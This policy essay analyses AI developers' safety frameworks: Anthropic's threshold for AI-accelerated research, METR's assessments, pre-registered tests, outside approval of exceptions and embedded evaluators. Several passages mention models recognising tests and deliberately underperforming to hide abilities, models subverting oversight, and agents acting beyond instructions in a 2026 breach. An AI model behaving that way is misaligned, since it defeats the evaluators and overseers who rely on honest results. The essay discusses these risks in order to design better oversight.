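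If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress has to run at three times its former rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a factor of two to three to allow for uncertainty, and assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to new algorithms. In Cotra's simple economic model, algorithmic progress then grows with the square root of labour. Without more computing power for experiments, a company therefore needs four times as much labour to double progress and nine times as much to triple it.

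Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra acknowledges that the assumptions are rough, but they explain why Anthropic warns readers not to confuse doubled progress with doubled productivity. A company whose researchers each got twice as much done would still be far from the threshold.

### From "less than 2" to "met"

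In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had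 not crossed it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, the same day as the review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks and held some fifteen interviews. The team examined internal data but did not try the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

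Most of the public evidence comes from an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but was very unsure of that share. Readers cannot check a large part of the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster.

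Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read it and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. But Anthropic wrote in a safety report dated 9 November that it did not consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

One day later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

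The words "observe or expect" permit this, and for good reason. By the time a benchmark trend shows that research has accelerated, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic had admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A threshold that counted only observed progress would also register an acceleration late. But an expectation is much harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic gave very little detail about this one. Zinner notes that the company did not name the future models, the acceleration it expected from them or the date, and METR lists Anthropic's forecasts among the material it could not share.

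### What pre-registration would have changed

Suppose that on 8 July, when version 3.4 took effect, Anthropic had recorded exactly how it would decide whether progress had doubled. The table below uses METR's published figures to illustrate some rules Anthropic might have chosen. The results are only illustrative because METR used a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic's two baselines could be higher.

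| Rule | METR's figure | Has Anthropic met it? |
|---|---|---|
| The central estimate is at least 2 | 1.9 | No |
| The central estimate is at least 2, with other developers' models included in the analysis | 1.4 | No |
| The lower end of the confidence interval is at least 2 | 1.5 | No |
| The upper end of the confidence interval is at least 2 | 2.8 | Yes |
| The central estimate is at least 1.5, as an early warning | 1.9 | Yes |

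All five are defensible ways to apply the word "double", and a company choosing among them in November would have known the result of each.

The analyst has other choices to make before calculating anything. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices such as how it assumed task difficulty to be distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The choice of models matters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic safety report, to about 1.9. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which examined the same general question, used four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and another with only the main numbered releases. Running several analyses is good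 practice, and a registered plan can include all of them as long as it states beforehand which one will decide the result.

A record would also have helped with simpler matters, such as how to treat missing survey answers. In its February risk report, Anthropic cited a survey of how staff used a model as evidence that automated research posed very little risk. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A trial protocol normally specifies how to handle missing answers, because researchers who decide afterwards can see which choice helps them.

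The harder part of the threshold to test is whether AI caused the acceleration. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of an earlier jump in the abilities of Anthropic's models, quotes the company attributing that jump to human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, but called this the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". It could have registered in advance whom it would interview, what it would ask and which answers would point to AI, but that would not have let outsiders read the interviews.

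Forecasts, by contrast, suit pre-registration well. The November determination contains no prediction specific enough to be proved wrong, but in July Anthropic could have asked several named researchers to predict its benchmark scores for January and sealed the answers. A rule might then have treated the threshold as met if their median forecast implied a doubling. Even if Anthropic had kept the details from competitors until January, the public would have learned then how accurate the forecasts were.

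Pre-registration might not have produced an earlier answer. Under a rule requiring a central estimate of at least 2, Anthropic would have had a definite "no" from the August estimate of 1.97, even though the uncertainty was far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2. A safety margin would have mattered more, because an early warning at 1.5 would have required the company to act in August instead of November. Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences, but version 3.4 has none for this risk.

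Anthropic's discretion also led it to a more cautious answer than some fixed rules would have given. It declared the threshold crossed when the main public estimate was still slightly below two, despite the pressure any company faces not to do so. A badly chosen rule could have given it an excuse to decide otherwise. This is a reason to let a company declare a threshold crossed on any evidence it finds persuasive, but declare one *not* crossed only by the method it registered.

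### Stale tests and models that notice

Fixed tests go out of date quickly. In November 2025, a post in *wunan's Shortform* relayed a researcher's complaint that all of Anthropic's tests for AI research ability were close to saturation, the point where models score so high that a test no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A company that had fixed its tests in 2023 and never changed them would now have tests that every model triggers, or tests of skills that no longer matter.

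That is a strong argument against writing tests into the framework, but a much weaker one against registering them separately for each model. Anthropic may be right that it cannot specify today how it will test the models of 2028, but it can specify how it will test a model it is about to finish training. The tests would be fixed in a record for each model, following a procedure set by the framework.

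If the company lodges the record a year before testing, the tests may be out of date, but if it waits until the day before, its staff will already have a good idea of the model's abilities from scores they saw during training. Lodging the record a few weeks before training ends is a reasonable compromise. A company that then finds a serious flaw in a test should be able to replace the test if it keeps the original in the record and explains the change, as medical researchers do.

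Publishing the questions also has drawbacks. They may end up in the text a developer uses to train its next model, even if nobody intends it. A developer could also train a model to do badly on them. And a detailed list of the steps at which weapon-makers usually fail is useful to weapon-makers.

The developer can avoid most of this by giving the questions to an outside body and publishing only a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The code later proves that the developer did not swap the questions. The outside body would also need someone competent to read the questions, because the code does not show whether they were any good.

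A more serious difficulty is that models may recognise tests. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. A model that realises it is being tested for weapons knowledge might deliberately do badly, and a low score would then be very weak evidence that it lacks that knowledge. Pre-registration does not prevent this, and a model may recognise a familiar, fixed test more easily than a new one.

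The developer could commit in advance to checks for whether the model is hiding abilities during tests. It might compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, or have a separate team train the model to reveal hidden abilities. The record should also state what happens if those checks fail. The cautious rule is to treat the test result as missing, so that the model cannot pass by appearing incapable.

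These costs are all small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, except perhaps the cost of false alarms. If a harmless model has a 5 percent chance of setting off each of five independent tests, a rule that acts on any single alarm will needlessly delay about 23 percent of harmless models. The company can lower that figure by requiring two alarms, but it will then miss more of the dangerous models. It should decide how many alarms to require before it has a finished model waiting for release.

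### Redrafting "if we judge"

The new version of the invented clause below replaces the condition that begins "if we judge". It keeps the definitions of significant help, required safeguards and deployment, and the rule that the head of safety decides doubtful cases in writing.

> If a model raises an alarm, we will apply the required safeguards before deployment, unless circumstances justify a different approach. We may update this policy. A model **raises an alarm** if it reaches the alarm score on any registered test, if we have not completed every registered test, or if any other evidence persuades us that it could significantly help someone build a biological weapon. **Registered tests** are those in a dated record that we file with an outside body at least 30 days before we finish training the model. The record lists the tasks, the tools and number of attempts we will allow, how we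 will treat missing results, and how we will check whether the model is hiding its abilities. If those checks fail, the test is incomplete. We will use at least 1 percent of the model's training compute to draw out its abilities. The **alarm score** is the score at which we estimate that a model would raise a person's chance of success by 5 percentage points, half the rise that counts as significant help. The record gives our reasons for that estimate. If a result is uncertain, we use the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval. We will publish the record with the results, but may withhold tasks that would help an attacker or spoil later tests.

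The company can no longer avoid its duty by running no tests, because an untested model automatically triggers an alarm. It also can't get a reassuring result from half-hearted testing without breaking the rule on compute. The third condition still leaves room for judgment, but only to add safeguards.

The weakest part is the estimate that connects a test score to a rise of 5 percentage points in someone's chance of building a weapon. No experiment can confirm it, and a company could set the alarm score too high, by mistake or on purpose. But the company would have to set the score before seeing the results and record its reasons where critics could later read them. Using half of the permitted rise gives some protection against an honest mistake, but the factor of two is as arbitrary as Anthropic's sixfold buffer was.

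Even if a model met every test for a threshold, the company could release it on schedule without safeguards if it decided that "circumstances justify a different approach".

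## Who outside management should approve an exception?

In the invented clause, the company that wants an exception also grants it. External sign-off would give that decision to someone outside its management. The candidates for this role differ mostly in how easily the company can replace them and what they can do when they disagree.

An adviser can warn management, but management still decides. An outsider who is also allowed to publish can embarrass the company. One with the power to delay can hold up a release for a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and one with a veto can stop it altogether. The table lists approvers roughly from least to most independent.

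| Possible approver | Who can replace them | What they do in an existing arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety officer | Usually the chief executive | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides, together with the chief executive, whether a risk assessment is adequate. |
| Board committee | The board | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees release decisions. |
| Trust | Depends on the trust's rules | Anthropic's LTBT has to approve certain risk reports. |
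| Contracted third party | The company, by ending the contract | METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic. |
| Regulator | The government | A regulator can block a release only where the law allows it. |

A safety officer works for management, so the officer's approval is not external sign-off. But the officer knows the models well and could refuse an exception within an hour. A regulator is much harder for a company to influence, but starts out knowing far less and may need months to decide. It is difficult to find someone who is both well informed and hard to dismiss.

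### When Anthropic's board and trust have to agree

Under version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic leaves most decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it, then share the decision with the board and the LTBT. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the two disagree.

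The rule changes when marginal risk plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that its model adds relatively little danger because other developers' models pose the danger anyway. In that case, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, which comes close to external sign-off. The argument badly needs a second opinion, since three companies could each release a dangerous model because the other two have one, and could each honestly claim to have added little danger.

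Anthropic does not say who decides whether marginal risk played a major role. The job presumably falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy. An officer who wanted to avoid a vote could give several reasons for a release and treat marginal risk as a minor one.

The timing of approval is also unclear. The board and LTBT approve a report, and Anthropic publishes reports every three to six months, not with each new model. Anthropic doesn't state that a release must wait for the vote, though the rule could be read that way. If Anthropic released a model two months after one report, the next might not reach the board and LTBT for another four months.

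### Reviewers who comment after the decision

Anthropic also provides for external reviewers, who can criticise a Risk Report but cannot block anything. A review is required only for significantly redacted reports on "highly capable" models. The LTBT must approve the reviewers and, since version 3.2 took effect in April 2026, can also request a review of any report.

Reviewers get good access, since Anthropic may withhold only what it legally cannot share or must keep back to protect its legal rights. They may publish their criticisms as long as they reveal no confidential information. But they receive the report up to a week after the board and LTBT do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their comments could therefore arrive 37 days after the board and LTBT received the report, and longer still after the chief executive approved it. Anthropic writes that it will try to work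 towards having reviews finished before the board and LTBT consider a report, and that it may require this later.

Anthropic also does not have to act on what reviewers write. In May, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, but METR agreed that the risk was very low, so the disagreement mattered little. If a reviewer found the risk unacceptable, Anthropic would be in an awkward position publicly, but it could still continue under the RSP.

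About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could confirm that the board and LTBT had voted on a report but would not assess whether they should have approved it.

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) compare options for who does the review, what information the reviewer sees, what the company discloses afterwards and how the findings affect later decisions. They sort these options into minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. They expect reviews to improve compliance, but warn of security risks, extra costs and damage to a company's reputation. Anthropic commits to a yearly review but leaves most of these choices open. It sets no rule on what the reviewer may see and does not promise to publish the findings.

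A yearly review suits rules that a company applies every week, because the company can correct any errors the following year. But a yearly review comes too late to stop a single exception that lets a company release a dangerous model.

### Did the November determination require a review?

Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research did not by itself require an external review. The review requirement applies to Risk Reports. The last one came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027.

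Even then, the review may not be required. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold, and the company did not base the November determination on any current model. It could therefore argue that the next report covers no highly capable model. The opposite reading is at least as natural, since Anthropic writes that the threshold is meant to reflect its definition of highly capable models, and the pace of research as a whole can meet the threshold.

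The LTBT can settle the matter by requesting a review, or Anthropic can commission one itself, as it has done before. But if Anthropic wants the determination to have the consequences outsiders would expect, it should amend the rule to require a review whenever the threshold is met, even if it can't identify a particular model.

### Who can overrule a release at OpenAI?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, can overrule the company's internal Safety Advisory Group or decide without it. That person also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. The group can ask independent experts for an opinion but isn't required to.

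OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved. But OpenAI does not need the committee's approval before every release, so the committee has to notice a problem and step in. If its approval were required, the committee could stop a release just by not approving it.

OpenAI has its own exception for marginal risk, which lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

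OpenAI's conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, but nobody outside management has to agree that OpenAI has met them. At Anthropic, two bodies outside day-to-day management must approve an exception, but the RSP doesn't set a minimum level of safeguards they must require. A better clause would combine OpenAI's conditions with Anthropic's approvers.

### Evaluators inside the company

Approvers who first hear about a model when the company asks for an exception will have to rely largely on the company's account of it. An embedded evaluator, who has nearly the same access as an employee, may already know the model.

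Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst dangers may come earlier, while a company is using the model internally, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, one of a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted beyond their instructions.

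Anthropic started giving METR such access in October 2026, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

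METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. For its earlier review of the August Risk Report, published on 5 November, METR worked under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

OpenAI announced four outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will look for models that try to subvert oversight. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI tests for deception and similar problems. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

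The table compares three of the arrangements. The details for METR come from Сизов, and those for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The details for Apollo come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
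|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of the public report | Narrow categories such as customer data, privileged legal advice and model architectures | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
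| Power to block a release | None | None | None |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours but makes an employee's warning much less useful when no document supports it.

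Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce takes disagreements first to its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate them to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, it can go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report. Transluce cannot stop a release, but it can raise its concerns with people who may be able to.

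Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

None of the published terms lets an evaluator at either company block a release or an exception. METR can only publish. Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can order the bank to change. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. Publication still helps, because a company will find it harder to approve a reckless exception if six outsiders are likely to hear about it.

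### Are the reviewers independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and any authority it has there lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit.

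METR has better protection against financial pressure. It says it is funded by donations, and that it accepts no money from frontier AI companies and no donations from their employees, though it does use large amounts of free computing from the companies. It has also criticised Anthropic publicly, for example in its May review, and a reviewer under the company's influence would probably have been less critical.

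That record isn't enough to predict how METR would behave with a veto. The reviewer would face far more pressure, because a refusal could block a product launch, while criticism only causes Anthropic some embarrassment.

Anthropic's rules for external reviewers address some of these concerns. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Neither the people doing the review nor anyone above them in their organisation can have relatives, romantic partners or housemates who work at Anthropic. The rules don't mention friends or former partners. Anthropic also says reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success, but an organisation could get 90 percent of its income from AI developers and still meet that standard.

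Large firms have different conflicts of interest. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR. Accenture doesn't need Anthropic's fees to survive, but part of its business is helping companies and governments deploy AI, so it might lose work if it concluded leading models were too dangerous to use. Goodfire may have a conflict too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but the possibility of another offer could still influence its staff.

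Requiring two approvers to agree is safer than relying on one if their mistakes are independent. If each would wrongly approve 20 percent of dangerous exceptions, together they would wrongly approve 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). But if both come from the same social circle and trust the same people at the company, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could stay close to 20 percent. Requiring agreement also means refusing more harmless exceptions. If each approver wrongly refuses 10 percent of them, two independent approvers would together refuse 19 percent (1 − 0.9²).

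### Too few people, and too little time

METR lists 25 technical staff on its website and has promised Anthropic the equivalent of about a quarter of them, while also working at OpenAI. According to a statement haggstrom quotes in *The situation we are in*, METR and other independent organisations are "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development and cannot keep up with the assessments that companies and governments request. If every developer needed METR's approval for every exception, METR would either become a bottleneck or start approving requests it had not properly read.

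If exceptions are rare, approving them takes less work than reviewing every model. An embedded evaluator would also know much of the background already. If a company asks for exceptions so often that the approvers can't keep up, it should probably rewrite the rule.

Speed may matter more, because exceptions are meant for unusual situations and some of those are urgent. A company might want to release a model early to help hospitals fix software that criminals are already attacking. A fixed deadline for the approvers would limit the delay. The company should also never need approval to be more careful, for example by withdrawing a model or adding a safeguard.

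### Can an approver keep secrets?

Companies have good reason to protect some of the evidence, since it might help an attacker or a competitor. But they can show it to an approver without publishing it, and they already share a great deal in confidence with employees, lawyers and, now, METR.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment of the company's research speed. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company that the missing information could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not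 to publish information does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it private.

Byrne is right about the distinction, although trade secrets may be at greater risk with a committee of politicians than with a small team using company laptops. An external approver's access should be settled before anyone asks for an exception. If the company can decide it afterwards, it can leave out the evidence most likely to lead to a refusal.

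Another problem is that the public has to trust the approver's judgment when the evidence is confidential. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous investigator from a friendly one, and companies can choose the friendly one. Cotra also doubts that outsiders can verify much yet, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove.

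This is a serious objection to asking an outsider whether a model is "safe", but an approver of exceptions can have a narrower job. If the framework requires safeguards that two teams of testers failed to break, and the company wants to release a model without them, the approver has to decide whether the company's reasons justify that. That still takes judgment, but the approver starts from a rule that the company admits it does not meet.

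### Waiting for good reviewers

Anthropic says its commitments are limited, and that it is treating external review as an experiment, because there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. A company that promised a veto too early might have to give it to people who are unqualified, overworked or careless with secrets. If the arrangement failed, other companies might take that as proof that outside approval doesn't work.

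But reviewers are unlikely to appear before anyone needs them, because few people will train for a job that no company has promised to create, and few funders will pay for an organisation without access to the models. Anthropic's experience supports committing early. In September 2026 its chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators before the details were settled. Within weeks, METR had a team inside Anthropic, and Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Some of this might have happened anyway, but Anthropic didn't have to wait for a mature industry before making the commitment.

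A company could commit now and phase in the approvers' powers. For the first six months they might only comment on exceptions, and for the next six they could delay them by 30 days. After a year they would have a veto. The company should fix those dates in advance, since otherwise it can always decide that the approvers aren't ready. If they prove incompetent by then, the trust could replace them without giving the power back to management.

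### Redrafting the exception

The invented clause allowed the company to skip the required safeguards if "circumstances justify a different approach". The version below replaces those words and keeps the earlier definitions of an alarm, the registered tests, the required safeguards and deployment.

> If a model raises an alarm, we will apply the required safeguards before deployment, unless the approvers grant an exception. We may update this policy. The **approvers** are the trust that elects most of our board and an outside reviewer chosen by the trust. Both must agree in writing before deployment. The trustees, the reviewer and its staff may have no financial interest in us, and may not be related to, live with or be in a relationship with anyone who works here. No more than a quarter of the reviewer's income may come from AI developers. We pay the reviewer's fee to the trust a year in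 advance, and only the trust can dismiss the reviewer. With each request, we send the approvers the test results, the safeguards we want to use instead, and our reasons. They may see anything our chief executive has seen and may question any employee in private. They have 14 days to decide, and if either has not answered by then, the request is refused. An exception covers one model and only the uses we described in the request. If our head of safety decides a doubtful case in favour of deployment, we will wait 14 days, during which either approver may reverse the decision. We do not need approval to add safeguards, delay a release or withdraw a model.

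If the company pays in advance, it cannot punish a refusal by cancelling the fee. It could still pressure the trust, so the trust needs secure funding and trustees whom management cannot remove.

If silence counts as a refusal, the company can still release the model once the required safeguards are in place, so the rule is less harsh than it may look. The deadline also gives the company a reason to send a complete file, because missing documents make a refusal more likely.

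Without the rule on doubtful cases, the head of safety could bypass the approvers by deciding that a weak filter met the definition of required safeguards, so the company would never need an exception. The rule will cause some needless delays, but the company can reduce them by raising doubtful cases well before release.

The limit on income may be hard to meet at first, because a specialised organisation that charges for its work could easily exceed it. A reviewer funded by donations, as METR is, would stay within the limit.

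The approvers could still grant a bad exception, and the public might never find out, because neither they nor the company would have to announce it.

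## What should a company publish when it overrides its own rule?

In 2023, METR proposed an exception clause that would let a developer openly break its own limits when reckless rivals leave it no better option. The developer would have to keep testing its models and working with governments on limits for every developer, including itself. It would also have to tell its employees, board and state authorities that its scaling was "no longer safe", and make clear that the catastrophic risks, including those from its own systems, were immediate.

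This clause gives nobody a veto. The company can still act, but it has to take responsibility for the decision, and someone has to state in a letter that the company's work is unsafe. Employees who read the letter can object or resign, directors can't later claim they didn't know, and officials can intervene if the law lets them. The clause can also delay a release without any letter being sent, because some executives would rather wait than send one.

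METR did not list the public among those to be told of an override. A company that told thousands of employees could hardly expect to keep it secret, but outsiders would still learn of it only through a leak.

### How later frameworks changed the clause

Anthropic's first RSP had a narrower exception than its second. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, quote the first as applying in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second covered any developer, including an ordinary competitor, that had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

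The table compares METR's proposal with the versions in the three companies' more recent frameworks.

| | When the company has to disclose | Who learns of it | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | It continues because rivals pose unacceptable risks and other remedies have failed. | Employees, the board and state authorities | The company is invoking the clause, and its work is no longer safe. |
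| OpenAI, April 2025 | It lowers its required safeguards because a rival has a dangerous model without comparable ones. | The public | OpenAI is making the change, and its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's. |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It finds that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead. | The public, subject to redactions | How Anthropic compares with competitors, how this affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to raise awareness and encourage regulation |
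| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. | "Appropriate government authorities" | Possibly the model's characteristics, test results and plans for reducing the risk |

OpenAI makes the clearest promise to tell the public, but it only has to acknowledge the adjustment, not describe the remaining danger. It sets no deadline, so the acknowledgement could follow the release. OpenAI also promises to share information to support its claim to be more protective than the rival, but doesn't say who will receive it.

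The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival is also easy to meet. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of 100 attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 10, OpenAI could let its own fall to 11 and still meet it. Most of the limit on weakening safeguards would have to come from OpenAI's other condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic has to publish much more. It will also acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This is close to METR's "no longer safe" wording. But METR would let a company go ahead only after it had exhausted the alternatives. Anthropic only has to report what it tried, a requirement a company could meet by reporting two meetings with officials.

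Anthropic's disclosures may also come late, because they go in its periodic Risk Reports. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes an analysis of that model's risks, but the RSP doesn't require the analysis to cover competitors, benefits or advocacy.

Google DeepMind makes the weakest promise. It "aims" to share relevant information where doing so "will facilitate safety of frontier AI", and a company could share nothing and still say it had aimed to. IAPS had asked developers to detail when they would alert governments to the risks they identified. Google DeepMind says in what circumstances it would share information but sets no deadline. One advantage of its clause over OpenAI's is that it applies even when no rival is involved, so it would cover a dangerous model released early to please a customer.

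### What a full justification would contain

A full justification would combine the best parts of these clauses. Suppose the imaginary company has a model that failed its safeguards test, and a rival has already released a similar one. The company could publish this notice, which is invented:

> On 3 March we will release Model A without the safeguards that our framework requires. One of our two outside teams got weapons advice from it after 140 hours. We cannot show that this release is safe. We are going ahead because another developer has released a model that gives the same advice freely, and because we expect to lose customers if we wait. The annex names that developer and includes our test results. Our model raises a science graduate's chance of making and releasing a weapon by 12 percentage points compared with having no AI, and by 1 point compared with having the rival's model. Our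 outside reviewer estimates the second figure at 3 points. The reviewer and the trust that elects most of our board approved the release on 20 February. The exception ends on 1 June, or sooner if the other developer fixes or withdraws its model.

The notice states the rule, the reasons for overriding it, the evidence, the added risk, who approved the decision and when it ends, so readers can identify which part they disagree with. The rival can deny the notice's claim about its model, and on 2 June anyone can ask whether the company has added the safeguards or withdrawn its own model.

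The most important figures to publish are the risk the company's model adds and the total risk from all models. Suppose existing models create a 1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and five companies then each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points. The first company increases the existing risk by a fifth and the last by only a ninth, so all five can call their contribution modest, but together they double the risk to 2 percent. If each company publishes only the risk it adds, readers cannot see the total.

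The evidence about the rival is likely to be the weakest part. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether its own competitor-related commitments apply. A company can test a rival's released models, but it usually knows much less about the rival's internal models or how the rival monitors its users. OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" the facts is therefore worth copying, and a company that can't meet it shouldn't be able to cite the rival as a reason for overriding its rule.

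### Has any developer invoked such a clause?

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly invoked one, although two companies have come close to needing to.

Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research was not an override. Under the RSP, meeting the threshold calls for measures that Anthropic has planned for itself, such as ambitious security research and logs of all critical AI development work. Anthropic only recommends the stricter standard, a strong argument that users, insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, for the industry as a whole. It can therefore continue without meeting that standard or needing an exception.

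However, Anthropic has promised to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it has crossed such thresholds and, "as relevant", whether it meets the matching standards. If Anthropic admits a shortfall in the next report and explains why it is continuing anyway, it will in effect have published a justification.

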